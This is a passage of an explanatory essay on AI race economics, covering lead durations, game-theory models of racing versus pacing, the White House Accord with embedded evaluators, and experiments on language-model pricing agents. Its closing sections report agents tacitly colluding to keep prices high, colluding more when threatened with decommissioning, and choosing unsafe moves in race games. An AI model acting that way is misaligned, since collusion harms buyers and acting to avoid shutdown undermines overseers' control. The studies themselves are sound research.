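| Chance that a technology is unsafe | What competition can do, compared with maximising joint profit |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Both firms release too early |
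| 60% to 73% | One or both firms wait when releasing would pay them jointly |
| Above 73% | Nothing, because neither firm releases early in either case |

As the risk rises, the expected loss from an early release first outweighs the gain in market share and eventually the value of the information too. When the risk is below 50%, an early release is profitable on average, so both firms release early even if they coordinate. The percentages are high because the liability is low. With a liability of 4.5 times the profit, as in the first example, an early release loses money on average once the chance that the technology is unsafe exceeds 18%.

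Within each range, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. The table assumes that firms avoid a rush driven only by fear of missing out, though such a rush could occur in the first two ranges. If the early firm keeps 60% of the market instead of 75%, the first range ends at about 55%. Choi and colleagues don't estimate what share an early AI company would actually keep.

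### How long leads last

Researchers have better evidence on how long a model stays ahead than on what the lead is worth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024 and that the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

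A model can lose its lead to a newer model from the same developer. Seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored higher. Some apparent changes of leader may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the error range for each is about 158 to 170. Scores for released models also don't show how far ahead a developer is with its unreleased models.

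Rivals have also become quicker at matching the leaders. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. The newsletter SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used another index and found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model had by then reached 60.

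This trend may have stopped. Epoch AI once put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, but its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some tasks, with six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise a model for particular tests and make it look more capable than it is, so the true lag may be longer.

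The United States has kept its lead longer than any company has. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven. A company that expects to lose its lead within weeks may therefore have less reason to hurry than a government that hopes to keep its lead for years.

Cheap substitutes limit what the leader can charge. In July 2026, a typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost about 90% less. Part of the price difference may reflect quality.

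Short leads have two opposite effects on the pressure to race. They make each win less valuable, but they also suggest that the developers are nearly level, which is when a little extra effort is most likely to change who wins.

### What keeps customers from leaving

A developer can keep its customers after losing its technical lead. Choi and colleagues expect switching to become harder as AI agents learn their users' habits and companies build their work around the agents. That prediction fits poorly with what gadget makers told Doctorow, which was that they could change suppliers with a click. But a company that only sends questions to a model loses less by switching than one whose agents have worked with its staff for a year.

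Even small switching costs can matter when leads are short. Suppose a new model is worth $50 a month more to a customer than the one she uses, but her current supplier will catch up in seven weeks. She would gain only about $80 by switching, so a switching cost of $100 is enough to keep her. If the new model stayed ahead for a year, she would gain $600 and switch. Frequent changes of leader can therefore protect companies that already have many customers, and make it valuable to win customers early.

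Developers can also use data from their customers to improve their models, which attracts more customers. But Choi and colleagues note that other economists expect this effect to be weak where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping.

### Could a lead become permanent?

Suppose the leading developer earns an extra $1 billion a month. A seven-week lead is then worth about $1.6 billion. At an interest rate of 0.25% a month, a permanent lead would be worth $400 billion. Even a 1% chance of a permanent lead would be worth $4 billion, more than twice as much as the seven-week lead. So even though past leads have been short, developers still have an incentive to race if they think the next one might be permanent.

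According to Choi and colleagues, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that a developer with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next generation faster, and may eventually get so far ahead that it dominates the market. The rising cost of training also reduces the number of developers the market can support.

AI that speeds up research lengthens a lead only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. If it doubles every developer's speed, a two-month lead shrinks to one month, because the follower covers the same distance in half the time. If it triples the leader's speed and doubles the follower's, the lead grows each year by as much progress as a developer used to make in a year. Rivals can use a released model for their own research, so a developer that wants a lasting lead has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

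Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models a similar process between two economies. The leader starts with better AI and uses more of it. Using AI provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies the technology and adopts it too. In simplified form, the gaps change each year as follows:

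change in technology gap = *b* × usage gap − *a* × technology gap

change in usage gap = *c* × technology gap − *d* × usage gap

If *a* and *d* are positive, the lead grows when *bc* is greater than *ad*. For example, suppose imitation and adoption each close a gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, so *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, *bc* is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies as fast as before. A lead can therefore become permanent without AI that improves itself. If AI's self-improvement widens the lead faster than imitation narrows it, *a* is negative and the lead grows whatever the values of *b* and *c*.

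A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more of them.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between the leader and the follower closed in about 20% of them. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the initial advantage and the speed of investment. Of these extreme cases, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress.

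These shares depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap compounds at random from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so progress was self-reinforcing from the start in nearly 63% of the simulations. The upper limit rests partly on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain in speed after rivals imitated it, a share nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people can keep it under control.

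Companies probably find it harder than countries to keep a permanent lead over their rivals. Employees can move to a rival and take ideas with them. A company that falls behind can also raise money from investors or a rich parent company, so it doesn't depend on its AI income to buy chips. But a company that falls too far behind can lose all its customers, and it has no territory of its own to fall back on.

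### Measuring the prize

The most direct measure would be the share of customers for a new ability that the first company to sell it keeps after a rival matches it. This is the share *k* in Choi and colleagues' model. In the first example, both firms would test before release if that share were usually 55%, and neither would if it were 75%. Companies have the sales records needed to estimate it, and a regulator could ask for them. Prices would also help, since a developer that can still charge more after its rivals catch up has gained something lasting by being first.

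The record of leads so far is weak evidence of whether AI research could make a lead permanent, because Amodei dates the great increase in speed to about the summer of 2026, when most of that record was already complete. The outside evaluators he proposes could provide better evidence by comparing developers' unreleased models and measuring how much each developer's own AI speeds up its research. Growing gaps between companies would suggest that being first is worth a lot, while equal increases in speed would suggest that it is worth less, even if every company were advancing very quickly.

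Developers' decisions depend on how much they think being first is worth, and they may overestimate it, as scientists racing to publish perhaps do. If so, publishing evidence that customers don't stay with the first company could make developers less anxious to win.

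## Whether rivals can slow down together

Developers may all want a slower pace and still keep racing, because each controls only its own speed. Antitrust law makes it risky for them to sign a contract binding them all. It therefore matters whether companies that care only about profit would ever hold back voluntarily.

### A dilemma or a matter of trust

The original game between North and South was a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test would have achieved nothing, because either firm would have cut testing even if it believed the other's promise. Once cutting alone meant losing customers, each firm preferred to do whatever it expected the other to do, so a believable promise to test would be enough for both to test. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

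Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the race to AGI between countries, mainly the United States and China, is an assurance game. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change them one at a time.

| One country's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
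| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects the harm a race does to its winner. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Even if AI did what its owners intended, they could still misuse it, and a country that feared losing could start a war to prevent its rival from winning.

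Supporters of racing expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance may require a very long lead, which a rival could shorten by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centres that run it.

These two changes alone don't make holding back a good choice. In the third row, racing is as good for a country as holding back if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races. The argument therefore depends on the last change, which assumes that countries can share safety research and reduce the risk of war by working together. With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If cooperation were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be more than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the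 numbers to matter, but the amount of trust a country needs depends on how large the numbers are.

Someone who expects the winner to gain permanent control could value racing alone at more than 5, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. In the first row, a penalty of more than 1 for racing turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

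### When self-interest is enough

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1.

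There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face the same hazard rate of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

The result is easiest to follow if the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves at the speed of safety, profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, at the price of the hazard λ. Both firms prefer pacing when

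λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Suppose it is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing down costs it (1 − *g*)α in growth and removes the hazard only until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile when

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, the relief each firm gets when its rival slows down too. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the rising hazard.

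| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing |

Below 0.5, both firms are better off racing, so an agreement between them wouldn't help. If the disaster would also harm outsiders, only a government would have a reason to slow the firms down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, but note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about harm to society.

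At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an interest rate of 3, in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If both firms race, the present value of the leader's future profits is 0.3448 times its current rate of profit. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, that value falls to 0.3396, because the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If the rival also slows down once the two are level, the value is about 0.370.

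The leader loses little if it slows down alone and could gain several times as much if its rival joins it. On these figures, it should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will follow. But it can't judge that chance from the rival's current speed, because a firm that is behind races to catch up even in the equilibrium where both eventually slow down. The leader therefore learns what its rival intends only after losing its lead.

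In Tan's model, firms never hold back, however bad the disaster would be, because a rival will deploy the same dangerous technology anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's restraint does reduce the danger, because the leader alone determines how far AI is above the safety threshold until its rival catches up.

The cutoffs depend heavily on how fast AI raises profits. If the interest rate of 3 stands for 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3% a year, and a racing firm's own progress raises its profits by only about 7% a year. If profits responded ten times as strongly, so that a firm's progress nearly doubled them every year, the cutoffs would be about 17% and 33% a year. Self-interest is therefore least likely to restrain firms in an industry growing as fast as AI.

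Faster safety research makes firms in this model more willing to pace themselves, whereas developers in Gan's model responded to better safety research by speeding up. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would gain less by going faster than safety allows. But if firms are already too far above the threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and even those that would have paced themselves from the start keep racing.

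Two firms can keep to a slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. This works in a model where both see exactly what happens. Among real companies, a false alarm could start the race the threat was meant to prevent. Firms that cooperate for profit may also accept more danger than outsiders would like. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns going above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by staying at it.

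### What rivals should know about each other

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice immediately that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and rivals first see the model when it is deployed. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't take away by racing later.

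The firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can if it is above the upper cutoff, however long models stay hidden. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if that delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time, or about 22 months if one unit is three years. At a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09 units, or about three months. Secrecy is therefore most likely to prevent pacing when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing attractive.

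Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could reveal a model's capabilities before its release. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams became less safe when they knew how close their rivals were.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model partly to its extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, luck also matters. The parameter *m* sets how decisive a lead is, and the odds that a team leading by *k* wins are *e*^(*mk*) to 1. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5, and 88% if *m* is 20.

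In an example with bitter rivals, making everyone's capability public increases the danger only when *m* is above about 6. In a less decisive race, a team gains little by cutting safety slightly. Teams that know they are far apart then become more careful, and only those that are nearly level still take large risks. When teams know only their own capability, they can't tell whether the race is effectively over, so more of them keep cutting safety. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, but a real developer always has some idea of it.

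Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms can respond to each other, which explains why they favour openness more generally. In the models of Armstrong and Emery and their colleagues, each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to what its rival does. A team that learns it is evenly matched with its rival learns only how much it would gain from a small cut in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can change speed at any time, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to respond. Their model also has no finish line. If a lead could become permanent, a firm might discover that its rival had sped up when it was too late to respond, and openness would lose much of its value.

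If an evaluator told rivals only whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit, they would learn less about who is ahead. But rivals that had all reached the limit would still learn that none of them was ahead.

Emery and colleagues find that restraint is even harder when the losing team's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each team then relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. When rivalry is strong (*e* = 0.9 on the enmity scale used earlier) and teams don't know their capabilities, they choose 45% less safety if the danger depends equally on both teams than if it depends only on the winner, unless they were already at the maximum.

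### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas with about 340 people playing in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved her 1.5 steps and gave her a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

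The player in front won a prize, or the players split it if they tied. A winner who had made unsafe choices could then lose everything, but the loser faced no such risk. The winner's chance of losing everything was her share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, which lists the game's payoffs, including a prize of 100. The table uses these payoffs to calculate what a player could expect from a nine-round race.

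| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

If players had to make one choice for the whole race, the groups with a maximum risk of 60% or 90% would be in an assurance game, since a player with a safe rival would do best to be safe too. But players could choose again in every round, so a player could break the tie with a safe rival by making one unsafe choice and win the whole prize at little risk. Similarly, companies that agree to slow down may be more tempted by a small violation that puts them just ahead than by an open race.

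Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. This may be because a single unsafe choice was worth about 100 in both groups, as the last column shows. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The players' behaviour depended more on what had happened in the race. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice rose by about 80% if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so others need to confirm them. If the patterns hold up, rivals may respond to restraint with restraint, but a single unsafe move can set off a series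 of others.

Pham and colleagues compared people with seven language models in two-player races, with 60 players for each model. People had made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. Similar averages could come from different behaviour. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but GPT-5-nano responded more to the distance between the players.

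The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using a different payoff rule for each round. More players didn't consistently lead to more unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last, much like the people who fell behind. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often in front (63%) than in last place (50%).

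A language model can make plausible choices in such a game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would advise a developer on how fast to go.

In both experiments, a player who acted unsafely risked only her own winnings, so neither tests whether fear of a common disaster makes rivals slow down. They fit commercial risks, such as a rushed product that fails, better than the shared hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

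### The Accord and the evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD, among others, attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

The Accord is one page long and voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

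1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. It also does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

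The Accord changes the payoffs in the models very little, because a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. It also doesn't necessarily help rivals see whether a company has sped up, because the auditor reports to the company's own board. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because their rivals would find out if they sped up.

Two months later, the companies were still setting dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they aimed to have the board committee meet by then. A government task force announced in October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell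 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The promises to admit embedded evaluators have gone further. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR laptops, office space and as much access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

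Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has the same reason to be lenient as New York's garages.

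Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

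In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators don't get the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI followed Anthropic only partway. This is some evidence that one company's commitment can prompt another's, as players in an assurance game would hope. However, admitting a few researchers is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so OpenAI's response doesn't show that either company would slow down if the other did. The evaluators may matter more later, because an agreement on pace would need someone who could check it.

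### Rivals abroad

An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind developers in China, who Epoch AI found were seven months behind on average. If both sides had been advancing at the same speed and only the American companies halved theirs, the Chinese developers would close a gap of that size in 14 months. After that, the Chinese developers would determine how far AI is above the safety threshold, so American restraint would no longer reduce the danger.

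The pause could last longer if the followers' progress depends on the leaders' progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a developer can catch up partly by training on a rival's models or stealing them. If half of the Chinese developers' speed came from copying, and that half slowed along with the American companies, the gap would take 28 months to close. Better security against theft would also slow the followers. Without it, a developer gains little by racing, since a rival can steal the result.

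How the other country would respond matters at least as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and cite a 2025 study that found no good evidence that China was trying to win a race to AGI. A country that races because it expects its rival to race can convince the rival that it must race too, even if the rival had not planned to.

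They see more promise in agreements that both sides can check. Training the most capable models may continue to require large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. More efficient training methods would make monitoring harder, and inspections could reveal the inspected country's secrets. Penalties such as severe economic sanctions would discourage cheating, but few researchers have worked out in detail how to enforce an agreement on AI.

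Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors suggested in 2025 that countries could deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. This could buy time for safety research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject the proposal. But as data centres became harder to sabotage, the threat would increasingly depend on missiles. A country that wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed might then start a war.

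Companies also have their own reasons to stress the foreign threat. OpenAI, for example, has argued that US rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the country in its competition with China. A developer's warning that foreign rivals will never slow down is therefore weak evidence about what those rivals will do. Its wish for a domestic agreement is also weak evidence that the agreement would benefit the public.

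## Whether competing AI agents undercut each other or collude

Two developers can keep to a slow pace if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it speeds up. Two shops can keep their prices high in the same way, if each expects the other to answer any price cut with one of its own, but the public wants the shops' restraint to fail.

AI agents could make it easier for sellers to avoid undercutting each other. They can check rivals' prices all day and respond within seconds, so a price cut wins few customers before everyone matches it. Economists call it tacit collusion when agents keep prices high without an agreement. Competition law targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

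### When a high price can last

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and all charge the monopoly price. Together they earn *M* per period, so each earns *M*/*n*. A seller that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost *M* for one period. After that, its rivals sell at cost and nobody makes a profit.

Whether the single gain is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar earned next period. It is below 1 because sellers prefer to have money sooner and because the market may not last. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), each round had a 95% chance of leading to another, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95. Charging the high price forever is worth *M*/*n* × 1/(1 − δ), so undercutting doesn't pay if

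*M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To keep the price high, two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. If *M* is 100 and δ is 0.7, each of two sellers can expect 50/0.3 = 167 from keeping the price high, which is more than the 100 from undercutting. Each of five sellers can expect only 20/0.3 = 67, so they undercut and the high price doesn't last. The fear of losing future profits, which kept sellers honest about quality in Klein and Leffler's model, here stops them from competing on price.

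Agents that change prices every day easily meet this condition. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, high enough to sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. But sellers also have to notice when a rival cuts its price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the probability that they do, ρ, to the condition. With two sellers and the payoffs above, the minimum discount factor is then 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 if the rival notices every cut and 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

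A high price is possible when sellers meet the condition, but they may still compete. The formula doesn't show how agents that can't talk to each other would settle on a high price, so researchers run experiments to see whether they do.

To compare results, they often use an index that places the sellers' profit π between the competitive level π*N*, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly level π*M*:

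profit index = (π − π*N*)/(π*M* − π*N*).

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn monopoly profits. Many of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two sellers each have a unit cost of $1 and buyers gradually shift towards the cheaper one. The competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. With 100 potential buyers, each seller earns about $22 at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price, so a profit of $30 gives an index of about two thirds.

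### From learning programs to language models

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used this market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers were Q-learners, simple programs that try prices and record how much profit each one brings in the long run, given what both sellers charged last time. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. Tran and Yu ran Q-learners in the same game for *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) and got a profit index of 0.86. Such programs learn slowly, however, and Calvano and colleagues treated learning as finished only after the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

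Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, which began widely adopting pricing software in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In a 2020 version of the study, profit margins in places with two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. If the software only helped stations understand their customers, a lone adopter's margins should have risen too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

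Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let them set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received its costs, up to 100 periods of market history and the plans it had written in the previous period. Prices stayed above the competitive level whether the instructions warned against actions that would undermine profit or pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and prices came close to the monopoly level.

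### What the agents see

Bichler and colleagues also tried a harsher market, in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller. A unit costs $0.10 and buyers will pay up to $0.36. The gain from each sale is always $0.26, and the price determines how the buyer and seller divide it.

| Two sellers | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Both use a model that sets a price every period and sees the full price history | 15% |
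| Both use a model that sees only a summary of its own results and updates every 25 or 50 periods | 95% |
| One uses the summary model, the other an older learning program | 72–84% |

The first two rows use the same language model. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in Calvano's market and ran each version five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model gave a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price. But hiding the rival's price cut the price index, which uses prices instead of profits, by about half, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. With all the changes together, the index was only 0.13.

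In the harsher market, hiding prices from one agent wasn't enough to restore competition. In a single run where one agent saw everything and the other saw only its own results, the market price averaged about $0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with almost $0.36 when the second agent could also see its rival's price. The agent with less information could still tell from its sales that high prices worked.

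The third row helps explain why companies might adopt such agents. The language model earned 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profits by undercutting a slower program, and buyers still did fairly well. Once every seller uses a language model, however, buyers' share could be 15% or 95%, depending on a technical choice that buyers never see.

### Who the agents face

Keppo and colleagues tested whether agents still collude when they differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano's market and ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled on a price of $1.80. Two that considered only the current period settled on $1.47, the competitive price.

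Prices for mixed pairs mostly fell in between. The price was $1.62 when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and $1.58 when only one of two patient agents had access to its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learner, the language model tried to keep prices steady, but the Q-learner didn't respond, and prices ended at $1.51 to $1.58. A difference in model size alone hardly affected the price. When the model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's lead, and the price was $1.78.

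More sellers made collusion harder, though less so than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues report prices 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. But they compare every price with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger markets:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Profit index |
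|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 0.36 |

On this basis, prices were about 23% above the competitive level with four sellers and 15% above it with five. The index assumes that all sellers charge the price shown, which for five sellers is the lowest price at the end of each run. The five agents never settled on a common price, seemingly because they had trouble coordinating. Impatience is unlikely to be the reason, since by the simple condition above a discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers.

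The number of sellers may matter less with other models. In Bichler and colleagues' harsher market, a group of four agents that saw the full history all ended at the highest possible price, while a group of three kept undercutting each other and then raising prices again. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

A newcomer doesn't necessarily bring competition either. In small pilots for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents based on the model GPT-6-Luna colluded in three of five markets. When the researchers replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the newcomer opened above the monopoly price, near the maximum price mentioned in its instructions, which ended the collusion by raising prices.

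### Messages and pressure from the boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five seller agents and five buyer agents trade metal over 30 rounds. Each could trade one lot per round. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Most sellers were based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In some sessions, the sellers could send each other messages. In others, the prompt also included a warning that a regulator was reading the messages, or a threat from the chief executive to decommission agents with poor profit margins.

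| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and a regulator | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and the chief executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| All three | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column divides total profit by the profit on an average trade. Prices were higher with messages, but there were far fewer sales, and the difference in profit could be due to chance. If everyone had traded in every round at $90, the sellers would have made 150 sales and earned $1,500. Agents that coordinate on a price buyers won't pay harm the buyers without benefiting their owners.

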